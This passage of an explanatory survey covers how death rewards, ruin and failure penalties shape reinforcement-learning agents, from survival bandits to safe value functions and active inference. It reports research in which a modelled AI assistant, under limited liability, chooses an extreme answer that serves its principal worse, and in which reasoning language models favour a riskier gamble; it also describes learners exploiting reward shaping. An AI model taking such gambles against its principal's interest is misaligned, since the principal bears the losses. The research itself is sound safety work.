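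Suppose a steady arm gives +1 with probability 20%, −1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, while a bold arm gives +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%. The bold arm has the higher average, 0.2 against 0.15. If the agent keeps pulling one arm, its chance of eventual ruin is the ratio of that arm's chance of −1 to its chance of +1, raised to the power of the budget B. With a budget of 1, this is 25% for the steady arm and 67% for the bold one. Over a very long game, the agent averages about 0.07 per round with the bold arm alone and 0.11 with the steady arm alone. It does best to build up its budget with the steady arm and then switch, which gives about 0.15. With a budget of 10, the bold arm ruins the agent only 1.7% of the time, so starting with the steady arm hardly helps.

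An agent that doesn't know the odds can't follow this plan exactly. Ordinary bandit methods try everything in the early rounds, which are the most dangerous here. Riou and colleagues conclude that a good policy must first stick to whatever seems to work, then explore carefully, and then settle on the arm with the highest average. They also prove that for any policy, there is a set of arms on which some other policy earns more, by an amount that grows in proportion to T. They therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat on one set of arms without doing worse on another, and they construct one for rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

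An agent that knows the total number of rounds, T, can tell when ruin is no longer possible. If it can lose at most 1 per round and its budget exceeds the number of rounds left, it can safely play an ordinary bandit. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead lets the designer set how strongly the agent should avoid ruin, rather than only maximising the reward collected before it.

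### Limited liability

In the setting of Riou and colleagues, no single loss is larger than 1, so an agent can only overshoot its budget by less than 1. The overshoot can be much larger when one loss can far exceed the budget. With the default death reward of 0, the agent ignores the overshoot, because it counts nothing after its death. Economists call this limited liability when it applies to the owners of a company.

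Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and can accept a gamble that wins 2 with probability 40% and loses 2 with probability 60%. The true expectation is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. But the agent can lose only the 1 it has, so it values the gamble at 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2.

Whether the agent accepts depends on F, the total reward it expects from later rounds if it survives. Assume for simplicity that F doesn't depend on the budget. Declining is worth F, and gambling is worth 0.2 + 0.4F, because the agent has a future only if it wins. It therefore gambles if F is below 1/3. An agent that had to bear its losses in full would compare −0.4 + 0.4F with F, and would decline for any positive F.

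A designer could subtract a penalty at ruin. Any penalty above 1/3 stops this gamble even if the agent has no future, but a penalty of exactly 1, the unpaid part of the loss, restores the true expectation of −0.4. Insurance mathematics uses a similar penalty. In *On Gerber-Shiu functions and optimal dividend distribution for a Lévy risk process*, Avram, Palmowski and Pistorius (2011) study a company that maximises the dividends it pays before ruin minus a penalty at ruin that depends on the shortfall.

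### When agents turn cautious or reckless

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out what limited liability does to an agent that plans perfectly over a fixed number of steps. They replace each reward R with a clipped reward, which is R or −b, whichever is larger, where b is the current budget. The value of a budget then has two parts:

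v(b) = expected clipped reward + the sum over all positive next budgets b′ of P(b′) × v(b′)

They call the first part limited liability and the second survival. In the gamble above, these parts are 0.2 and 0.4F. Limited liability makes large risks attractive, and survival makes them unattractive.

Their running example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. The user ends the conversation when it runs out.

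| Action | Possible rewards | True expected reward | Expected clipped reward at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme, very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, it gives the extreme answer, even though the moderate one is better on average. It can lose at most 10, so losses of 20 and 100 are equally bad for it, and only the probability of a loss still affects its choice.

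Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward. As in the survival bandit, a budget that covers the worst loss at every remaining step is large enough. They also prove that an agent with a small budget and little time left may choose the action with the best upside, regardless of how bad its losses could be.

If the budget is small and much time is left, the agent tends to choose the action most likely to keep it alive. The theorem guarantees this choice if the safest action raises the chance of surviving the next step by at least (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max, where ε is the immediate reward the agent gives up, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of its future across the budgets it might have. If it gives up 8 and its future is worth between 680 and 700, an increase of 4 percentage points is enough.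 According to the paper, this threshold falls towards 0 as the horizon grows. That is true in the assistant example, where asking for more detail always rebuilds the budget, but it may not be if a poor agent has no safe way to recover, because v_min then stays well below v_max.

### The person who pays the rest

The unpaid losses may fall on someone else. If a trading program bankrupts a firm, the program stops collecting rewards, but its owner may still face the debts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare the agent with its principal, the human it acts for, who bears every loss in full. In the last round of the assistant example, the principal wants the moderate answer, worth 7, but gets the extreme one, worth 4.5.

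Lowering the bad outcome's reward further doesn't help, because at a budget of 10 the reward is clipped to −10 whether it was −100 or −1,000,000. The paper's first remedy is therefore to raise the reward of good alternatives. It proves that a designer can always steer the agent away from an outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that leads to it. Asking for more detail meets this condition, and in the last round a bonus of just over 8 makes the assistant choose it.

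Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that if the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the very bad outcome at low budgets. That seems too pessimistic. Only the moderate answer can leave the user merely dissatisfied, so a designer could make the assistant prefer the moderate answer by attaching a positive reward to this outcome. The drawback is that this would reward the assistant for dissatisfying people.

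A separate death reward, which the budget doesn't clip, avoids this problem, but a fixed one works badly here. With a fixed penalty D for ruin, the moderate answer is worth 8 − 0.1D and the extreme one 9 − 0.05D, because the moderate answer ruins the assistant twice as often. Raising D therefore increases the extreme answer's advantage over the moderate one, and once D exceeds 160 the assistant only asks for more detail. No value of D makes it give the moderate answer. A penalty equal to the unpaid loss makes the moderate answer worth 7 and the extreme one 4.5, which are the principal's own values.

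The paper's other remedy is a longer planning horizon, which gives the agent more to lose and so makes it take fewer risks. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the safer action's survival advantage. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the extreme answer at low budgets once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

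In the paper's simulations, agents with small budgets and long horizons play safe for so long that they earn much less than the best action would earn without the threat of ruin. A longer horizon with a fixed end also only postpones the gambling, because an agent that is still poor near the end again has an incentive to gamble.

### A small test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also describe a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin pays or costs $10 with equal probability. Without ruin, a player who maximises expected winnings would always choose silver, but a player who starts with $1 can lose only that $1. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start.

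Five language models of the time were given the game. When it lasted ten rounds, all five chose silver. When it lasted three, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7) chose gold if told to think as long as they needed and silver if told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver.

The paper presents this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and the printed answers support that caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro applies limited liability correctly in its calculation for three rounds. Its calculation for ten rounds reaches the right answer but mistakenly charges the player the full $10 in the last round. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose gold with hardly any calculation.

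### Growth and decline

An agent can also gamble near ruin when its reward counts every loss in full. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent whose state S is its distance from a catastrophe. At S = 0 or below, the process ends with a fixed value V_cat, which is 0 or negative. A safe action moves the agent by a fixed amount. A risky action moves it up by a larger amount with probability p and down otherwise. The reward for each move is the change in S, even when the move ends in catastrophe, and the agent maximises its expected discounted reward.

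Chen distinguishes two regimes. In growth, both actions improve the agent's position on average, and the risky one improves it more. In decline, both worsen it, and the safe one worsens it less. Judged by the next reward alone, the agent should always take the risky action in growth and always the safe one in decline. Near the catastrophe, Chen finds the opposite:

| | Growth example | Decline example |
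|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| V_cat | −100 | −100,000 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best policy near catastrophe | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

In the growth example, one bad gamble is fatal at a distance of 30 or less, so the agent moves away from ruin in steps of 1. In the decline example, the safe action is fatal at a distance of 16 or less. Only a win can postpone ruin, and postponing it helps because discounting makes a later catastrophe less bad. At a distance of 10, certain ruin is worth about −95,000 and gambling about −87,000, so the agent gambles. Chen calls this the hail Mary effect, after the desperate last pass in American football.

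Chen solved the model for 495 parameter settings, including 343 in growth and 69 in decline. The paper reports the same reversal in both regimes, and in all 69 decline settings the agent gambles in the states nearest the catastrophe. A program that learned by trial and error, without being given the odds, reached almost the same values as the exact solution. This was possible because it restarted after each of its many catastrophes.

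### The ratio of value lost to value gained

To measure how much losses matter to the agent, Chen divides the value that a loss destroys by the value that a win creates:

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(after a loss)] / [V(after a win) − V(S)]

People often seem to weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, a finding from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. Chen's agent has no such preference built in, but in growth its λ settles above 1 far from the catastrophe whenever losses are at least as large as wins. In the growth example, λ settles at 2.23. Even with wins and losses of equal size and a discount factor of 0.95, it settles at 1.55 when p is 55%, 2.14 when p is 65% and 4.34 when p is 80%. Chen doesn't claim that this explains human behaviour.

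A high ratio doesn't mean the agent is cautious. At a distance of 300 in the growth example, a loss lowers the value of the agent's future by roughly 0.14 and a win raises it by roughly 0.06. The ratio is still 2.23, but both amounts are tiny compared with the rewards of −30 and +24, so the agent takes the risky action every time.

Chen finds that V_cat has no effect on the level at which λ settles, but it has a large effect on what the agent does near the catastrophe. At a distance of 7 in the growth example, with V_cat at −100, climbing to safety has a value of about 32 and gambling about 9. With V_cat at 0, climbing would have a value of about 34 and gambling about 45, so the agent would gamble before climbing all the way out.

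The hail Mary effect also depends on V_cat being low enough. At a distance of 10 in the decline example, gambling beats certain ruin only if V_cat is below about −360. With the −100 of the growth example, the agent would take the safe action and end at once, because staying alive brings further losses and the catastrophe isn't bad enough to be worth postponing. So the 69 decline settings don't show that every declining agent gambles near ruin.

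The discount factor does change the level of λ, which is higher for less patient agents. For equal wins and losses with p at 65%, λ settles at 2.66 when the discount factor is 0.85, at 2.14 when it is 0.95 and at 1.92 when it is 0.99. In decline, discounting is the only reason to gamble. Ruin is certain under every policy, so the benefit of postponing it shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, and for any fixed V_cat the hail Mary effect eventually disappears.

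## How large a penalty keeps a learning agent out of a trap

Chen's model gives the catastrophe an explicit value, whereas most training programs use 0 by default. To learn the value of a state, a program usually adds the reward it has just received to γ times its estimate of the next state's value. If the episode has ended, there is no next state, so the program uses the reward alone. This amounts to assigning a reward of 0 to every later step, as AIXI's formulas do. Agents trained this way tend to prolong the episode if their step rewards are positive and to end it quickly if they are negative.

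### Alive bonuses and imitation

Designers of simulated walking robots often correct for this by hand. Suppose a robot that can't yet walk can either stand still for a reward of 0 per step, or lunge forward, which gives 0.5 per step for 20 steps before it falls and the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, standing is worth 0 and lunging about 0.09, so the robot lunges. The usual fix is an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen. With a bonus of 1, standing is worth 1 and lunging 0.27. By the shift identity, any bonus above about 0.11 makes standing the better choice.

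A bonus that is too large may keep the robot from learning to walk. Once the robot can stand, walking may give an extra 0.5 per step but risk a fall. With a bonus of 1, the robot accepts a risk of falling of up to 33% for that lasting gain, but with a bonus of 5 it accepts at most 9%.

The same bias appears in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's behaviour. In one family of methods, a classifier estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the learner's reward is some function of D. One such function, −ln(1 − D), is never negative. Suppose the expert leaves a maze in 10 steps. A perfect copy, which the classifier can't tell from the expert, has D = 0.5 and collects 0.69 per step, or 6.9 in total. A learner that wanders the maze with D = 0.1 collects only 0.105 per step, but after 66 steps its total exceeds the perfect copy's.

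If the reward is ln D instead, it is never positive, and the bias is toward ending the episode early. Suppose the expert walks for 1,000 steps. A perfect copy collects −693, while a learner that falls over on its first step, with D = 0.01, collects −4.6, so even a good optimiser can learn to fall early. The designer can remove the bias by letting the classifier also score the steps after an episode ends, so that the program learns the death reward along with the others.

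### A failure that comes late

The right size for an alive bonus or a failure penalty is not obvious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty size from the reward range, the discount factor and the time it takes to fail.

Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the unsafe states, such as a car touching a pedestrian. Other states lead to an unsafe one whatever the agent does, as when the car is too close to brake in time. They call these states irrecoverable. The engineer doesn't have to identify these traps, only to know a number H such that failure always comes within H steps of the act that made it inevitable. For the car, H is the time it takes to stop.

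After a failure the agent receives −C at every later step, so C is the death reward with its sign reversed. The derivation compares the best that can happen after a fatal act with the worst that can happen after a safe one, in an environment without chance:

1. After a fatal act, the agent receives at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. This is worth at most (1 − γᴴ)r_max − γᴴC.
2. After a safe act, the agent can stay safe forever and receives at least r_min per step. This is worth at least r_min.
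3. The safe act is therefore always better if the first value is below the second, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, C has to exceed 0.11 at γ = 0.99 and 1.87 at γ = 0.9. Longer delays need much larger penalties, especially for short-sighted agents:

| Longest delay before failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.87 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
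| 100 steps | about 37,600 | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 steps | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ | about 23,200 | 1.72 |

An engineer who knows only these quantities needs a penalty at least this large, because the environment might offer exactly the two extremes compared in the derivation. Adding a constant c to every living reward correctly lowers the required C by c, so an alive bonus above 0.11 makes C = 0 sufficient when H = 10 and γ = 0.99.

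The formula has the same form as the earlier rule for capping the risk an agent accepts, with γᴴ in place of the probability p. A C of 0.11 therefore does little when chance is involved, because the agent will still accept a risk of up to 90%.

### From the formula to simulated robots

An agent that has to learn how its world works can't apply the formula exactly. Suppose instead that its model predicts a set of possible next states that includes the true one, and that the agent values each action by the worst state in the set, much as the max-min agents did. Thomas and colleagues prove that if at least one action valued this way is worth at least as much as receiving r_min forever, the action the agent chooses is safe. If the model is very uncertain, there may be no such action, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

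Their program, SMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses them to simulate 10 steps ahead from states it has visited. After each episode, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. It departs from the theorem by averaging over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst, because the worst case made it too cautious and probably hindered exploration.

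They tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The reward was forward movement minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ended when the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. They removed the alive bonuses from the three standard tasks that had them, so the reward wouldn't already encode safety. Every program ran five times on each task, with γ = 0.99.

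SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four existing safety methods that don't use a model, with a fraction of their failures. A version with C = 0 learned about as quickly as SMBPO but failed more often. The experiment also included a version with C = 0 and the alive bonus restored, but the paper's discussion doesn't compare it with SMBPO. In theory that version is SMBPO with a different value of C, but the two may learn differently in practice because a bonus raises the estimated value of every state the robot can survive in, while a penalty lowers only the estimates for states near a failure.

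Later work has reused the argument. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies it to programs that learn from recorded data without acting. Under the same assumption of failure within a fixed number of steps, it derives a threshold and pushes the estimated values of unsafe actions and of actions the data don't cover below it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets its penalty for safety violations in the same way. Its driving agent must also keep the average of a learned prediction of danger, called "fear", within a tolerable range.

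### Why larger penalties are harmless in theory

The bound gives a sufficient penalty but doesn't show whether a larger one would distort the agent's other choices. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) answer this question for deterministic systems in *Safe Value Functions*. They divide the states into the viability kernel, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and the rest. They apply a single penalty at the moment of failure, after which nothing more happens.

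If the time from leaving the viability kernel to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and so does any larger one. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so its size doesn't affect their value. Once the penalty is large enough to make every unsafe policy suboptimal, the agent chooses the same behaviour as one that is forbidden to fail. If a penalty of 1,000 is enough, a penalty of a million produces the same optimal policies.

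The formula from Massiani and colleagues agrees with the one from Thomas and colleagues. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and failure after 10 steps, Thomas and colleagues get a penalty C of 0.106 per step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. Massiani and colleagues get 11.6, which is higher by 1 because their agent still collects a reward on the step on which it fails.

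A large enough penalty also gives every doomed state a lower value than every state from which the agent can stay safe. A designer who has the value function can then identify the doomed states with a simple cut-off, without knowing in advance which they are.

Some models don't satisfy the limit on the time to failure. Suppose a robot is balancing a broom that leans slightly too far for it to recover. The smaller the excess, the longer the broom takes to fall, and in an idealised model there may be no longest time. Massiani and colleagues point out that the smooth models engineers like often allow unlimited delays, although real systems don't, and they suggest approximating the smooth model with one that has a limit.

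### Penalties in a world with chance

The theorem doesn't apply when the designer tolerates some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a reward of 1 but leads to failure. The designer's limit on discounted risk allows the agent to take the fatal action with a probability of up to 10%, and the best policy takes it with exactly that probability. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the fatal action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good, so no penalty gives the agent a reason to settle on 10%.

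Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to environments with chance, and it runs into a related difficulty. They call an action acceptable if the agent can keep its probability of ever failing below p, and assume that every other action leads to failure within H steps with probability q or more. For rewards between 0 and 1, their main condition is

C > (1 − qγᴴ) / (qγᴴ − p)

This makes sense only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But according to the paper, q can't exceed p, and γᴴ is below 1, so the denominator is negative and no penalty meets the condition. The trouble is that one action may carry a risk just below p and another a risk just above it. If the second gives much more reward, a penalty harsh enough to rule it out would have to outweigh that reward through a tiny difference in risk.

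The formula works if there is a gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks. Suppose acceptable actions carry a risk of at most 1%, and all others lead to failure within 10 steps with probability at least 50%. At γ = 0.99, a C of 1.24 is enough. If that minimum is only 2% instead of 50%, C has to exceed 121.

### The Minmax penalty

Some designers want the agent to make failure as unlikely as it can, whatever the task's rewards. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that achieves this for all task rewards within given limits. The paper bounds this penalty using the environment's diameter, which measures how long an episode can last before the agent reaches a safe or unsafe end, and its controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices can change the probability of a safe end.

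The reasoning behind such a bound is short. Suppose every episode ends, there is no discounting, and step rewards lie between r_min and r_max, a range that includes 0. Let the diameter be the largest number of steps that any policy takes on average. A riskier policy can then collect at most (r_max − r_min) × diameter more than a safer one. Let the controllability be the smallest amount, other than 0, by which switching policy can lower the probability of an unsafe end. The safer policy is then always better if the penalty is larger than

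(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

For example, suppose that in a chain of states, rewards lie between −1 and 0 and every ordinary step gives −1. The agent can walk two steps to a safe exit, for a total of −2, or take one step into a hole, which gives x instead of the step reward and ends the episode. It chooses the exit if x is below −2 and the hole if x is above −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since the reward range is 1, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1.

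Any x below −2 keeps the agent safe for all task rewards in the range, but an x above −2 works for some of them and fails for others. With x = −1.5, the agent jumps when ordinary steps give −1. If they give −0.5, walking to the exit gives −1 in total, so the agent walks.

Chance in the environment lowers controllability and raises the threshold. Suppose the agent has only two routes, and each step gives a reward of −1. The short route takes 2 steps and ends in the hole 15% of the time, while the long one takes 4 steps and ends there 5% of the time. The long route is better only if the penalty for falling is more than 20, because its 2 extra steps lower the risk by 10 percentage points. If they lowered it by 1 point, the penalty would have to be more than 200. The formula gives thresholds of 40 and 400, twice as high, because it allows for the worst task rewards in the range, not just these.

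So the formula gives a penalty that is certainly large enough but may be much too large. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the true Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their practical algorithm estimates the safer of the two bounds from the values the agent is already learning.

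Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their method in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, and where noise sometimes disturbs its moves. Depending on the amount of noise, the agent learned either a short safe route or a longer one. The results were similar in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, although the theory's assumptions don't hold there. The learned policies were safer than those of competing methods, and solved the task when that didn't compromise safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that the other methods usually tolerate a fixed amount of cost, often 25, so part of the difference reflects their own method's stricter aim. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier Safety Gym benchmark in which plain penalty methods beat algorithms designed to respect explicit limits.

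### What an oversized penalty costs

Even if larger penalties never harm the optimal policy, they can make it slower to find. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that the time to learn grows when the penalty is too large. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty C by hand in SMBPO, a larger C led to substantially fewer failures but slower gains in reward. Massiani and colleagues expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and numerical trouble, and advise choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theorem places no upper limit on it.

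Early in training, the agent's policy is clumsy, so it often fails near anything dangerous. If the penalty is huge, it learns to stay far away from places that a skilled agent could pass through safely. The theorem compares finished policies and does not cover how the agent learns them.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the agent set the penalty itself. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. This adds no number for the designer to tune and works with any standard learning algorithm. The paper reports that agents learned safe policies in simulated control tasks with many variables.

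If the estimated values lie between 0 and 100, this rule sets the penalty at 100, so death is worth −100. An agent in the worst state would then accept a risk of death of just under 50% to reach the best one. This limit is loose, but it may tighten during training, because the estimates for dangerous states fall as the agent learns about them, and the penalty grows with the range. The rule's effect also still depends on where 0 lies. If every life were worth between −10 and −5, the penalty would be 5, and death at −5 would look as good as the best life available. An agent that started with estimates near 0 and remembered them would set the penalty at 10, which makes death only as bad as the worst life.

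### Starving, surviving and hiding

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) shows the whole range of outcomes in one small world. Its agents move around a 5 by 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Either source may be empty, and an agent can only find out by going there. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store at most 30. At 0 it is dead and can't move.

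One of their agents follows active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. It has no reward in the usual sense. It minimises a cost with two parts, one for ending up in states it doesn't prefer and one for getting uninformative observations. Preferences take the form of probabilities, and the designer gives being dead a probability of one in a million. The programmer also has to enter a terminal cost, the total cost of all the time after death, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three values with γ = 0.99:

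| Terminal cost | Equivalent cost per step of being dead | Implied preference for being dead | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, the same as for any other state | Starves itself |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | Survives and explores |
| 1,382 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Lives much longer but uses little of the grid |

The second column is the terminal cost times 1 − γ, as for any terminal value. With a terminal cost of 0, the agent calculated that a nearly dead state was better than a well-fed one. This is probably because observations away from food are uninformative and therefore costly, so a wandering agent incurs a cost on most steps until it dies. The suicidal agent with negative rewards has the same problem, but here it arose because a programmer left a boundary value at 0.

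Only the penalty of 1,382 is consistent with the one-in-a-million preference that the designer had already stated. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote nevertheless used 100 in their main experiments, because it gave an agent that both survived and explored. That is a reasonable choice for comparing behaviour, but it means they chose the penalty by looking at the results rather than deriving it from the stated preference.

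The effect depends on how randomly the agent acts. Its policy has a precision setting, and at higher precision it more reliably picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The preference for starvation appeared at precisions up to about 2.5. At high precision, the three terminal costs gave nearly the same behaviour. This fits the theory of safe value functions fairly well. An agent that makes no random mistakes can avoid death while giving up little, so a larger penalty changes nothing. An agent that sometimes acts at random always runs some risk, so its expected cost rises in proportion to the penalty. Higher precision also reduced exploration. With the terminal cost at 100, raising the precision from 0.5 to 10 lengthened the agent's average life from 539 steps to 4,883, but at the higher setting it spent 99.8% of its time at a single food source.

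Their other agent also gets a terminal value of 0 but avoids death. It follows the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future paths as varied as possible. In these experiments, its reward at each step was the entropy of its own choice of action, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. Entropy is never negative, and it is 0 for a dead agent, which has only one action left. The agent therefore loses future reward by dying, as expected from Martin and colleagues' theorem for non-negative rewards, and nobody has to tune a penalty. When its energy was above about 15, it roamed the grid, and below that it headed for food. It travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8 for an active-inference agent that lived about as long.
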